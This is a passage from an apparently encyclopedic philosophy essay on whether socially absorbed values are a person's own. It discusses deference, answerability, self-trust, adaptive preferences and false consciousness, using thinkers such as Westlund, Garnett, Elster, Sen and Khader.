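Killmister acknowledges that her theory resembles Meyers's. She also includes self-knowledge and self-definition, but separates them from three further dimensions of autonomy: knowledge of the world, forming an intention that reflects one's motives, and carrying out that intention. Each dimension is a matter of degree. Self-definition is the fully informed endorsement that Killmister looks for in Meredith's case, a stricter standard than Christman's non-alienation.

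Her example of Sally shows why the dimensions need separating. Sally wants coffee to keep her awake while she finishes a paper, and she has a principled aversion to decaf. If she drinks decaf by mistake, her act is less autonomous because she is wrong about what is in the mug. If she has real coffee but her arm flails when she reaches for it, she fails to carry out her intention. Neither mishap makes her aversion to decaf any less her own. Self-definition is therefore the dimension that matters most to whether an absorbed value is authentic, while the others show how someone may fail to live by a value that is fully hers.

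Killmister can also explain some of the harm that socialization does. If a girl learns that people like her are irrational, she may come to distrust her own perceptions and so be unable to use what she knows. If she learns to distrust all doctors, she may lack the information she needs to choose a treatment. In each case we can identify what the upbringing damaged without first having to call it oppressive. But Killmister gives no formula for combining the five dimensions, and a woman may fully endorse a value while knowing very little about the world. A profile of her on all five dimensions would be more informative than an overall score, but it would be hard to establish because nobody can easily tell what she would endorse if she had full knowledge.

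### How well Meredith and Julie reflected

Killmister describes both women as having reflected, and for Meyers much depends on how they did so. Meredith might notice that her partner's remark hurt her, remember changing her appearance for an earlier boyfriend, and talk to a friend who has had implants. She might imagine living with the result after the relationship ends, and be able to refuse even if he sulked. If she still wants the surgery after this, Meyers can count the decision as her own. If she only compares surgeons and prices, she is reasoning well about how to satisfy a wish she has not examined.

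Meredith could decide carefully about the surgery without ever asking whether she wants to go on shaping her life around what men find attractive. She would then have episodic autonomy about the operation but lack programmatic autonomy about the policy behind it. Julie needs the same skills. If she leaves her partner only because his remark broke a rule her parents taught her, and never asks what she wants from him or from her own life, her refusal may be less autonomous than Meredith's consent.

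## Deference, self-worth and answering for oneself

A woman could have every skill on Meyers's list and use them all to work out what her husband wants. Thomas Hill's essay "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) describes a wife who comes close to this. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he finds a better job in another city, she moves with him and gives little weight to her own friendships. Nobody forces her to defer, and he does not defer to her on other matters in return. She forms few interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. She is happy, and she is proud of how she serves him.

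Hill thinks this Deferential Wife lacks self-respect. *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill, 2012) explains that one way to lack it is to fail to appreciate one's equal basic rights as a human being. A person may not know she has these rights, or she may know and value them too little. For example, the Deferential Wife may never have learned that a wife has a right to refuse sex, or she may know this and think it hardly matters.

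The Deferential Wife is mistaken about her moral standing, but it is not obvious how this bears on whether she governs herself. Michael Garnett points out in *Ghost-Written Lives* (2023) that a country can govern itself badly and still govern itself. Showing that she lacks autonomy therefore takes more than showing that she is wrong about what she is owed.

The Deferential Wife passes Frankfurt's test of wholeheartedness, because she wants her husband's wishes to move her and has no inclination to change this. Her endorsement of her desires therefore does not show what is wrong with her deference. Garnett thinks every theory that looks for the real self in a person's actual psychology will have the same trouble, because people can build their characters around almost any value. The Deferential Wife may have learned to defer from the same parents who taught her to be honest, and she may have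 thought equally hard about both. In *The Abnegated Self*, Nellie Wieland describes the extreme case, in which I want whatever B wants and accept a reason as mine only when it is B's. She argues that my desires can then be coherent, last for years and have my full higher-order approval, although I have taken all of them from B.

### Westlund on answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund looks for the fault in how the Deferential Wife responds to questions. Suppose a friend asks why she gave up her choir to move, and she replies that her husband wanted the job. If the friend asks why his wishes should settle the matter, she replies that he thinks a wife should follow her husband. She can always answer, but only with her husband's reasons. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, calls deference deep when a person hears every challenge to her commitments as addressed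 through her to someone else.

Westlund argues that self-government consists at least partly in a disposition to hold oneself answerable to others' critical perspectives for the commitments that guide one's actions. Since this is a disposition, a person can have it when no critic is present, and the critic she answers may be imaginary. She must also feel that she owes a reply to a legitimate challenge, though she need not win the argument or explain herself to everyone who demands it. The Deferential Wife may be able to examine objections and construct arguments, but she does not expect herself to do so.

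Westlund contrasts the Deferential Wife with an Anti-Feminist, who could lead an identical life and also thinks that women should be subordinate, but has her own reasons. She might say that a household needs one head, and that she has watched couples ruin their marriages by arguing over everything. If a friend objects that her husband is hopeless with money, she sees that this is a problem for her view and tries to answer it. She can be self-governing even if she is wrong on every point.

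According to Westlund's dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), deep deference also undermines a person's capacity for fully reciprocal relationships. That seems plausible, since a couple cannot decide together where to live if one partner has no view except the other's.

### Losing trust in one's own judgement

Some people do not answer for themselves because they have come to think they are unfit to. In "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994), Paul Benson describes a passionate, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability, and she becomes helpless and disoriented and loses her sense of self-worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she can still reflect critically. She doesn't resist the change, because she bases her low opinion of herself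 on reasons that a respected scientific establishment accepts. She may therefore pass Christman's 1991 test.

Benson concludes that a free agent must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of demands she thinks others might appropriately make. In a 2005 essay, he develops this into the idea of claiming authority over one's actions, which means standing behind them and speaking for them. This requires less of the agent than Westlund's account does. Killmister suggests that "because I wanted to" would be a sufficient answer, since the person need only own up to the action, not justify it.

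Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod make a similar point about self-trust. Govier discusses victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves and think less of their competence and judgement. She argues that reflection cannot make such a person autonomous if she cannot rely on her conclusions. McLeod describes Anna, who had a miscarriage at six weeks and was in turmoil but could not say what she felt. People often tell women who miscarry that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, and Anna's sense of incompetence came partly from others' failure to sympathize with her grief. For McLeod, self-trust is optimism about one's competence and moral integrity. It must also be justified, so someone who overrates her judgement can fall short too.

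But the Deferential Wife may not feel incompetent. Westlund observes that such a woman lacks a sense of her own worth in one way, because she puts her interests second, but has it in another, because she takes pride in playing her role well. Similarly, Benson's college student, who ties her worth to her looks, may feel able to defend her appearance by the standards of the fashion industry. Self-worth is thus a poor guide to whether someone has absorbed a degrading norm, since the norm can be the source of that self-worth.

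The physician's wife differs from both of these women. Her husband has mainly taken away her confidence in acting on the tastes and ambitions she already has, rather than giving her new ones. If she recovered that confidence, she might care about the same things as before. Her case supports self-trust as a competence condition, but it gives little reason to think that her values had stopped being hers.

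Westlund agrees that severe self-doubt can undermine autonomy, but she does not require a separate belief in one's own worth. She regards answerability as a form of self-respect. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, Benson (2011) replies that a person must consider herself competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself answerable. He may be right about many people, but the case of the proud self-subordinator shows why the required belief would be hard to specify.

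### A chosen life of deference

Garnett locates the Deferential Wife's loss of autonomy in the relation between her will and her husband's. He doubts that the trouble lies in how she answers for herself, because some deferential people understand clearly what they are doing and can defend it. On his definition, a person is disposed to practical deference if she takes the fact that someone else wants something to be an especially weighty reason in itself for bringing it about, whatever it is.

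A robber's threat gives his victim a reason to do whatever he wants. If he demands her ring instead of her purse, she has just as much reason to hand over the ring. The Deferential Wife gives her husband's wishes the same kind of force without any threat. Garnett concludes that she has let him rule her. Self-rule requires at least that others do not rule us, so this explains her lack of autonomy without appeal to a true self.

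Ordinary trust in experts does not fit the definition. Suppose a patient reads an email in which his doctor admits that she hopes the medicine she prescribed will harm him and that she thinks another would suit him best. If he defers to her expertise, he will take the other medicine, because he is following her judgement rather than her wishes. Love does not fit either. A daughter who cares about her elderly father may refuse to let him move in if she is sure that he needs a care home, while a merely obedient daughter would take him in because he asked. Garnett also describes a Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own but will not help him to smoke. If he never returns her care, he exploits her, but Garnett denies that she lacks autonomy, because the devoted parent of a baby would then lack it too.

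The Deferential Wife could still have chosen her deference freely. Garnett compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army and enlists during a war. Once at the front, she must obey orders and cannot leave, but this is the life she chose. Garnett says such a person has second-order autonomy, because she directs her life as a whole, but lacks first-order autonomy within it. He calls the Deferential Wife "autonomously nonautonomous". The same would apply to a nun who vows obedience, if she treats her superior's wishes as reasons in themselves. Dworkin was right that she can take the vow autonomously, but she has less autonomy afterwards.

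Unlike the soldier, the Deferential Wife could stop obeying tomorrow, which is why Garnett thinks she keeps her second-order autonomy. But he argues that something is still missing, and gives the example of a young man who wants to be an architect but takes over the family farm because he believes a son should defer to his father. The man never decides that he was wrong, and he often imagines the other life. Garnett calls his life partly "ghost-written" because he has chosen to let his father write the plot.

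Garnett thinks that parents harm their daughters by teaching them to defer to men, because daughters who learn this lesson will live less self-directed lives. He can accept that deference may become one of the daughters' own deepest values, which would make the harm harder to undo.

### Whether answerability smuggles in a moral ideal

Westlund describes her account as formal, or content-neutral. The commentators in the 2011 symposium on her work questioned this. Benson argued that holding oneself answerable already means accepting a standard, and that people disagree about when a challenge is legitimate and what counts as a reply. For example, a novice who thinks only her abbess may question her vocation disagrees with a philosopher who thinks anyone may.

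Christman argued that Westlund's account faces a dilemma. If answering critics matters because it makes a person think her commitments through, then a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions, and relations with other people are not essential. If it matters because people ought to relate to one another in this way, the account depends on an ideal that reasonable people reject.

Westlund replies that a person can be answerable without believing in answerability. The novice may sincerely deny that she owes outsiders an explanation and still feel the force of an outsider's objection to that denial. Westlund adds that theorists of endorsement likewise do not require anyone to endorse their theory. This is a good defence against the charge that only people with liberal opinions can pass her test. It works less well against Benson, because someone still has to decide which challenges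 are legitimate before we can say that a person has ignored one. Westlund leaves the standard of legitimacy open to debate, and she grants that formal accounts may all have more substantive content than their defenders have thought.

### People of faith

Naomi, who still holds the Calvinist faith of her childhood, may cite the Bible when asked about how she lives. If asked why she trusts the Bible, she may say only that it is the word of God. Westlund wrote in 2003 that an Anti-Feminist who gave pat answers of this sort would only be expressing her resistance to discussion. Killmister objects that foundational beliefs often allow no deeper justification. She argues that, on Westlund's account, the deeper a conviction lies, the less autonomous a person is in acting on it. Julie, for example, would lack autonomy if she left her partner because of an unshakeable belief that women should not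 mutilate their bodies.

Westlund's later reply helps with part of this. She requires people to have a certain humility, meaning openness to the possibility that some of their commitments will turn out to be indefensible, but she does not require them to defend their commitments successfully. Naomi can run out of reasons and still listen when her brother tells her what the church's discipline did to him. She would fail Westlund's requirement only if nothing he said could count for her as a challenge.

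James Rocha raised the opposite case in the symposium, using Clayton Bigsby, a character from a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who does not know that he is Black. He has written many books defending his views, and Rocha thinks Westlund must call him autonomous even after he learns the truth. Westlund disagrees, because Bigsby is comically unable to consider that he might be mistaken. Having plenty of arguments is therefore not enough to make a person answerable, and someone who has run out of arguments can still be answerable.

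Yet the requirement of humility still excludes some convictions that most people would want to keep. Many of us cannot seriously consider that torturing children for fun might be fine. Westlund could say that we understand the challenge and find it easy to answer, but Bigsby would say the same about his critics. Even if such certainty showed that a belief controls a person, it would be strange to infer that the belief isn't hers.

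### Confident answers after hypnosis

Killmister uses an anecdote from the hypnotist Albert Moll to show that people will answer for actions that are plainly not autonomous. Moll told a hypnotized man that, after waking, he should take a flower-pot from the windowsill, cover it with a cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and when Moll asked him why, he said that the plant had looked cold, so he had wrapped it up and put it near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. Killmister allows that the story may not be fully reliable, but people do often invent explanations for what they have done and believe them.

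Benson would exclude this case by adding conditions that rule out mind control and a serious lack of information. Killmister replies that these conditions alone would then exclude the case, and that we can't work out what counts as mind control from the idea of claiming authority. Westlund can say more simply that answerability is only one necessary condition of autonomy, so an answerable person may lack autonomy for some other reason. But she then has no explanation of what went wrong in the flower-pot case.

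Garnett's discussion of hidden deference suggests a test. A wife may always have excellent reasons for doing what her husband wants, some of which he has given her. To find out whether she acts on those reasons, we have to see what she does when they diverge from his wishes. If she praises the schools in Leeds when he wants to live there, then praises the schools in Bristol when he changes his mind, her preference did not depend on the schools. Moll's subject would presumably have wrapped the plant on a hot day too, and given some other explanation. A person's answer is evidence of self-government only if they would have acted differently had the answer been false.

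The same check can show that someone who seems deferential is not. Garnett imagines a woman who has wanted a grand, conservative married life since her youth and chooses a husband who wants her to live that way. She dresses as he likes and entertains his guests, but she would look for another husband if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda.

### Women nobody has challenged

Rocha thinks Westlund's account is too generous even without Bigsby. It counts a woman under the Taliban as autonomous if she has absorbed the view that she is inferior and can defend it against any challenge. He finds it strange to say that she controls her life when the values that guide it undermine her basis for respecting herself. But he denies that her lack of autonomy would entitle anyone to overrule her. He argues that we owe respect to anyone capable of autonomy, whether or not they have achieved it, so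 persuasion is the only acceptable way to change her mind. Wieland also defends treating self-abnegating people as intact agents, partly because people need others to engage with them for their agency to flourish.

Natalie Stoljar asks about women who never meet a critic. If autonomy requires only that such a woman would respond to a challenge, she could count as autonomous without ever reflecting, which was Westlund's own objection to tests of imagined reflection. If autonomy requires an actual response, she lacks it just because nobody has challenged her. Stoljar adds that people develop the disposition to respond through education and open debate, so girls who are kept out of school may never acquire it. In the later chapter *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy.

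Westlund accepts that a woman can be autonomous even if nobody has ever challenged her values. She thinks most of us hold some deep values that we have never had to defend, and that being open to rethinking them makes a real difference. This is reasonable for people who have that openness, but it does not help a girl whose upbringing never let it develop. In that case, Westlund can only agree with Rocha that oppression may damage autonomy more often than we would like to think.

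### What Westlund conceded about ownership

In 2009, Westlund described two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place, though only one is willing to respond to objections. Westlund held that a commitment is a person's own only if she is prepared to answer for it. Stoljar replied that the difference between the women cannot lie in their authentic selves, because each regards her faith as essential to who she is. Christman agreed, arguing that if the woman who is unwilling to respond learned to answer her critics, she might return to exactly the values she started with, and these would have been hers all along.

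Westlund accepted the point. She now thinks authenticity has more to do with whether a value belongs to a person's integrated identity, and that autonomy and authenticity do not always go together. Her concern is responsibility for one's motives. Upbringing may have shaped a woman's commitments by an obscure process she never controlled, but if she holds herself answerable for them, they are open to her review and no longer control her.

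Westlund seemed to reject the socialization argument's premise that a value is a person's own only if it comes from her self. After the concession, she no longer has to dispute that premise, because a person can govern herself by a value without first establishing whose it is. This is some comfort to anyone who worries that her parents gave her everything she believes. But it does not show whether those beliefs are her own, and a woman who cannot answer for her faith may still hold it as authentically as one who can.

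Deference does bear on ownership in a narrower way. Suppose the Deferential Wife supports her husband's political party and would switch parties as soon as he did. Her devotion to him may be as much hers as any value she has, but the party's principles are not, because her support for them depends on his. Bicchieri's distinction between a social norm and a moral conviction works similarly, except that a social norm depends on a whole reference network rather than one person. Naomi's faith does not depend on her parents in this way if she would keep it after they left the church.

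### Whose reasons Meredith has

Suppose a friend asks Meredith why she wants larger breasts. If she can say only that her partner would like it and, when pressed, only that he knows what suits her, her deference looks deep, and Westlund would deny that she is self-governing here. If she says that she enjoys being admired and thinks the risk is worth it, and she takes her friend's worries about surgery seriously, Westlund would count her as self-governing, even if she absorbed her love of admiration from magazines. Benson would also want to know how she regards her own judgement, because her partner might have spent the past month telling her that her doubts about him were hysterical, and she might have begun to believe it.

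Garnett would ask what Meredith would have done if her partner had preferred smaller breasts. If she would have booked a reduction just as readily, she treats his wishes as reasons in themselves. She may have freely chosen to live like that, and her wish to please him may be entirely her own, but her wish for larger breasts is borrowed from him. If she would have dismissed the idea of a reduction, his remark only prompted a wish that is based on something else she cares about.

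If Julie left because her mother had always said to leave such men, and she could not say why or see that the question was hers to answer, Westlund would have to judge her less autonomous than Meredith would be if she had thought of her own reasons for the operation.

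## Preferences fitted to limited options

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983 (Elster, 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to show how people can come to want only what they can get. The fox's circumstances shaped his preference, whereas a deferential wife's husband might tell her what to want.

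Elster's immediate target was utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian would see no loss, because the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them. Elster concluded that the fox's preferences can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

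### What Elster counts as adaptation

Elster uses the term "adaptive preference formation" for cases where a person unconsciously stops wanting something she cannot have, because it is frustrating to go on wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of this as a "blind psychic process."

Elster distinguishes sour grapes from other ways that people's wants come to match their options. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education. He then comes to prefer farming. If he eased the pain of his loss by telling himself that doctors lead wretched lives, he is like the fox. If he instead worked on a farm for a season and found that he loved it, his preference changed through learning. Elster's sign of learning is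 that the new preference would survive if the medical schools reopened, whereas a preference formed by sour grapes would reverse.

Bob might also have decided that brooding was pointless and deliberately cultivated an interest in soil and weather. Elster calls this character planning, and Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended it. It usually makes a person think better of what she has, rather than worse of what she lacks, as the fox does. In precommitment, the preference comes before the limit. If Bob already preferred farming but feared that his parents would talk him into medicine, he might let the application deadline pass on purpose.

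On Costella's definition, a person has an adaptive preference when she loses the options she ranked best and, as a result, comes to rank the best remaining option strictly above the ones she lost. The change need not be unconscious, so the Bob who planned his change of heart has an adaptive preference too.

Both definitions start with someone who wanted something and then found they could not have it. Few people absorb norms that way. A girl in a village where only boys go to school may never have wanted to go, so she would have no earlier wish to give up.

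### Lifelong habituation

Writers on economic development therefore use a wider notion of adaptation that includes preferences formed by a lifetime of getting used to very little. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), and Sen discussed them in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health. Only about 2.5 per cent of the widows said so, and none called her health indifferent.

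The widows were probably not so much healthier. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) reports that India had only about 93 women for every 100 men, although women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. But the survey figures don't show whether the widows had come to expect so little that they felt well, or felt ill and thought it improper to complain. Sen also mentions the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. An answer for her family would be poor evidence of what she wanted for herself.

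Sen argues that such attitudes make sense to the people who have them, because someone who sees no prospect of change can spare herself disappointment by wanting less and taking pleasure in "small mercies". These attitudes can also help preserve the limits that produced them. Sen treats a household as a bargain in which husband and wife both gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how they divide the gains. Other things being equal, if a wife values her own well-being less, any resulting change in the bargain will disadvantage her. She may get less food, and then become used to that as well.

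Sen takes this to show that contentment is a bad measure of how well someone's life is going. He does not infer that the wife's aims belong to someone else. People can have goals besides their own well-being, and a mother who gives her children the larger share may be pursuing such a goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti hated the abuse but considered it part of what every woman has to endure, something that came with depending on men and leaving her own family for a husband's home. She eventually left him.

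Unlike the fox, who decided the grapes were sour, Vasanti thought a life without beatings would be better, but did not think it was available to a woman like her. Her sense of what she could expect or demand had adapted. Frankfurt would call this resignation, and someone can be resigned to a thing without valuing it. It would therefore be wrong to say that Vasanti had come to value a violent marriage, authentically or not.

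### Whether hidden influence is what makes a preference alien

Some philosophers treat adaptive preferences as the clearest examples of non-autonomous preferences. Elster also thought they were not autonomous, and offered a test for ruling them out. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free not to do it, then necessity has not shaped her want. Ruth, the observant Jewish woman, could answer her office's messages on a Saturday, so by this test her wish to rest is not adaptive. But the test covers only the options a person has now. A woman may have learned to want a secluded life when she had no alternative, and still want it after she gains other options.

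Ben Colburn's "Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences" (2011) agrees with Elster's verdict but finds his explanation of it incomplete. Colburn's own explanation runs as follows.

1. A person is autonomous to the extent that she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by it.
2. She has not decided for herself on a preference if it depends on covert influence, meaning an influence that could not work if she knew about it.
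3. Adaptive preference formation depends on covert influence.
4. So preferences formed in this way are not autonomous.

The fox illustrates premise 3. He could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he also believed that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. The Bob who planned to love farming knows why he did it and still loves farming. Colburn can therefore condemn sour grapes and approve of character planning, although both fit a person's wants to her options.

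This principle is useful for absorbed norms in general because an ordinary upbringing can pass it. Naomi knows that her Calvinist parents taught her their faith, and she still believes it. The principle also differs from Christman's test of non-alienation. Christman asks whether a person would repudiate a value once she knew its history, while Colburn asks whether the influence would still have worked if she had known about it. A woman might cheerfully accept that she had been fooling herself and yet find that the preference had gone.

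Premise 3 is much less convincing for lifelong habituation. A widow in Singur might have said truthfully that she did not miss good food because she had never had any. Knowing this would not have made her want such food. Vasanti, too, openly linked her acceptance of the abuse to her dependence on men. Colburn could answer that these are not adaptive preferences in Elster's sense, but they are the cases that worry people most about norms learned in poverty, and covert influence does not explain that worry.

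### Khader on flourishing

Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that the problem with an adaptive preference is its effect on the person's life. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we have reason to think they would not have formed it under better conditions. Basic flourishing includes health, nutrition, safety and some education, and Khader expects people from different cultures to agree broadly on these.

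A woman may eat last and least so that her husband and sons have enough. She may have thought hard about this, knowing that she is underfed but also that a weak husband would lose his job and a wife who demanded more would lose her place in the house. Her reasoning is good and her love for her sons is her own. Khader still considers the preference inappropriately adaptive, because it damages her health and she would probably drop it if there were enough food and her position were secure.

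Khader objects to calling this a lack of autonomy because that puts the defect in the woman's mind when it may lie in her choices. It also suggests that her judgement is suspect in general, although she may be accepting a bad bargain in one part of her life to protect something she values in another. Khader recommends that development workers discuss such preferences with the women who hold them and try to improve the conditions around them. (Whether outsiders may ever go further and override a preference belongs to the dispute about paternalism.)

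Khader's account explains why we can object to a preference without denying that it is the person's own. But it needs a standard of flourishing, and it covers only preferences that do serious damage. Meredith's wish for breast surgery, for example, is compatible with basic flourishing if the operation is reasonably safe, so her wish would fall outside Khader's definition even if she had never met a man who wanted anything else.

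### Whether adaptation matters in itself

If the fox's preference is suspect because of covert influence, and the underfed mother's because it damages her flourishing, the fact that both are adaptive may explain nothing further. Dale Dorsey defends this conclusion in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), arguing that when an adaptive preference is suspect, it is always because of some other fault that non-adaptive preferences can also have.

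Limited options alone do not seem to explain why some preferences are troubling. Suppose one woman prefers village life because she has never been able to leave, and another prefers it after years in several cities. If both know and love their villages, the first woman's preference seems no less her own, even though it came from a narrower life. Now suppose a rich man with every opportunity thinks he deserves his wife's blows. His self-contempt is as worrying as it would be in someone who had no way out, though a lack of options did not produce it.

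Dorsey is right that a limited range of options alone is not enough to infer that a preference is inauthentic. Everyone's preferences depend on what was available, including their languages, their friends and the century they live in. But a history of narrow options can still give us a reason to look for self-deception, ignorance or fear that we might otherwise miss.

Options can also matter to freedom without affecting ownership. Costella notes that most political philosophers would deny that Bob becomes as free as he was before just by changing his mind. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she argues that alternatives are valuable partly because people express what they care about by rejecting them. Bob may now sincerely love farming, but becoming a farmer no longer expresses a choice of farming over medicine, because he could not have become a doctor.

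Rosa Terlazzo argues in "Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?" (2017) that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person's well-being from the standpoint of one time in her life and good for it from the standpoint of another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. Suppose a girl of sixteen could train as an engineer or marry early, but her family allows only the marriage. By forty she has built her life around her household, and a sudden move into engineering would make her miserable. Domestic life may now be better for her than engineering would be, but it may still be true that the girl of sixteen would have done better to become an engineer.

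Terlazzo thinks this holds whether well-being consists in pleasant experience, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods or the development of human capacities. Her claim is about what is good for a person, but it suggests similar caution about whether a person's values are her own. The woman of forty can truthfully say that her household is central to who she is, but that gives us no reason to excuse the people who left her without a choice at sixteen.

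### Staying in a violent marriage for religious reasons

In *Autonomy, Gender, Politics* (2003), Marilyn Friedman considers women who stay with abusive partners. Friedman holds that a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants and values that she has reflected on and reaffirmed, without too much interference from coercion, deception or manipulation. If a woman believes that marriage is a lifelong vow before God, and has considered leaving but reaffirmed the vow, her decision to stay can be autonomous, however bad it is for her.

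Friedman treats autonomy as a matter of degree above a threshold. A person who reflects well enough to cross the threshold counts as autonomous, and others should respect her choices accordingly. She may still be less autonomous than someone with better options or someone who also values her own independence. So Friedman can hold that the wife's decision is autonomous even though the marriage makes her less autonomous than she could be.

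Domestic violence affects how its victims reflect on their marriage vows. A woman who spends her days working out how to avoid the next beating has little freedom to ask what her vow requires, and she may find it easier to think of herself as faithful than as trapped. The vow has a good claim to be her own value if she would still stay when her sister offered her a safe home and her husband could not follow her. If she would leave at once, then it was fear that kept her in the marriage.

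Even then, her valuing fidelity does not mean that she values enduring violence. She could live apart from her husband and still regard herself as married until death. Friedman's earlier advice to take persistent unhappiness seriously also applies here, because the wife's misery may be evidence that she has misunderstood her vow or no longer believes in it. The threshold does not settle how much reflection is enough when her church has taught her that even considering separation is a sin.

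### Contented and troubling adjustments

People who grow old or become disabled often come to care about different things, and others rarely doubt that these new interests are their own. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticized dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as an adaptive preference, because doing so assumes that disability makes a life worse. A test for adaptive preferences should therefore not rest on assumptions about which lives are worth wanting.

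Offering the lost option back is too crude a test of an adjusted preference. A seventy-year-old who gave up running for birdwatching because of ruined knees might run again if a surgeon could repair them, but her love of birds would be no less real. A better test combines Elster's idea of reversal with Colburn's concern about hidden influence. Suppose the person fully appreciates what she is missing, sees how its absence shaped her preference, and imagines that she could have it without penalty. The adjustment is contented if she would still find her present pursuit worthwhile for its own sake, even if she would no longer choose it. If the pursuit appealed to her only because she belittled the alternative or believed there was none, the adjustment is troubling.

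The birdwatcher passes the test because she can admit that running was glorious and still want to see the swifts return. The fox fails it. Vasanti's acceptance also fails, since nothing about the abuse appealed to her and she put up with it only because she saw no way out.

But someone can pass the test even while others are treating them badly. A man who uses a wheelchair may love spending his evenings reading, although he first turned to books because the town hall, the pub and the cinema all have steps. His love of books is real, but the town should still build ramps. Terlazzo's point about transformation raises a different problem. To appreciate a missing option fully, a person may have to live with it for years, and by then her answer may reflect who she has become and be little evidence of what she valued before.

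The test is weakest where habituation began at birth. For example, a widow might have eaten one plain meal a day since girlhood and see it as a form of devotion. She can't remember what she is missing, and she will judge any description of it by standards she learned while going without. She passes the test if she says she finds the single meal worthwhile for its own sake, but she might have said the same if her family had never given her enough to eat and had taught her to call it piety.

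## False consciousness and oppressive norms as grounds for discounting a value

A widow may see going hungry as piety because her family taught her that widows deserve less food than other people. Her contentment then depends on a false belief that benefits the relatives who eat her share. Marxists and feminists call this false consciousness, which means believing a false picture of society that helps keep oneself or others subordinate. Some philosophers conclude that a value based on such a picture is not the person's own, however carefully she has reflected on it.

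### From Marx to Geuss

Friedrich Engels used the phrase "false consciousness" in a letter of 1893. *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three accounts of ideology in Marx's writings (as a superstructure, as the ideas of the rulers, and as false consciousness) and argues that he developed none of them in detail. Later writers used false consciousness to explain why a subordinate class accepts its position even when it has the numbers to resist. In *No Duty to Resist*, Widdows (2022) describes the idea as the claim that members of such a class don't see their disadvantage and may even believe they benefit from it.

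People can make this error without anyone deceiving them. In a chapter of the anthology *Ideology* (1994), Jon Elster borrows an example from the historian Paul Veyne. A dependent man in the ancient world could see that he owed his food and safety to his master, so he concluded that a society without masters would be intolerable. But he knew only what would happen if he alone lost his master. Elster adds that feudal lords protected their serfs mainly from other lords, much as a gangster offers protection from rival gangsters. A wife with no income can make the same mistake as the dependent man if she correctly sees that she would be destitute without her husband and infers that women need husbands.

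Elster also warns against explaining a belief by its usefulness to the powerful. The illusions of an oppressed class often benefit its rulers, but he finds it hard to imagine how that benefit could cause the illusions. Showing that a norm of wifely obedience benefits husbands is therefore not enough to explain why wives accept it.

*Theories of Ideology* summarizes the philosopher Raymond Geuss's three ways of criticizing an ideology. An epistemic criticism is that people form and spread the beliefs in faulty ways. A functional criticism is that the beliefs have bad effects, chiefly that they support an unjust social order. A genetic criticism is that people will have conclusive reasons to reject the beliefs once they understand how the beliefs arose and spread.

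The genetic criticism suggests that people can test a belief by asking whether they would keep it once they knew why they held it. Suppose a doctor tells a Victorian girl that studying would damage her womb, and she believes it only because the doctor said so. She then learns that doctors had no evidence for this and wanted to keep women out of their profession. This does not prove the belief false, but it removes her only reason for holding it. If she valued a quiet domestic life only because she feared for her health, she loses her reason for valuing that too.

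A value can survive informed reflection even if the beliefs that first supported it do not. A woman may learn that preachers praised female modesty because it made wives easier to govern, and still like the reserve it gives her with strangers. She would also pass Christman's test of non-alienation. A critic who wants to discount her modesty has to appeal to something other than her own informed judgment.

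### Internalized oppression and deformed desires

In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward use "internalized oppression" to mean a person's internalizing oppressive stereotypes, biases and prejudices about a group she belongs to. The feminist philosopher Sandra Bartky called it psychological oppression and wrote that its victims "become their own oppressors". But it need not shape everything a person thinks. In 1903, W. E. B. Du Bois described seeing himself both through his own eyes and through those of a society that denigrated Black people. Someone in this position may flinch at a stereotype he knows is false, and it would be wrong to count that stereotype among his values.

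The philosopher Ann Cudd distinguishes false consciousness from the "deformed desires" that depend on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cudd holds that oppressed people come to desire what oppresses them and turn away from goods, and even needs, that they would otherwise want. The encyclopedia applies this to Benson's student, whose desire for endless beauty treatments comes from values that oppress her and would not have arisen without the oppression.

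A desire is not deformed merely because it would not have arisen without oppression. A woman who spent her life fighting racial segregation would not have wanted to do so in a society that had never been segregated, yet her commitment is clearly her own. The student's desire differs because it rests on a false belief about her worth and harms her.

### Stoljar's feminist intuition

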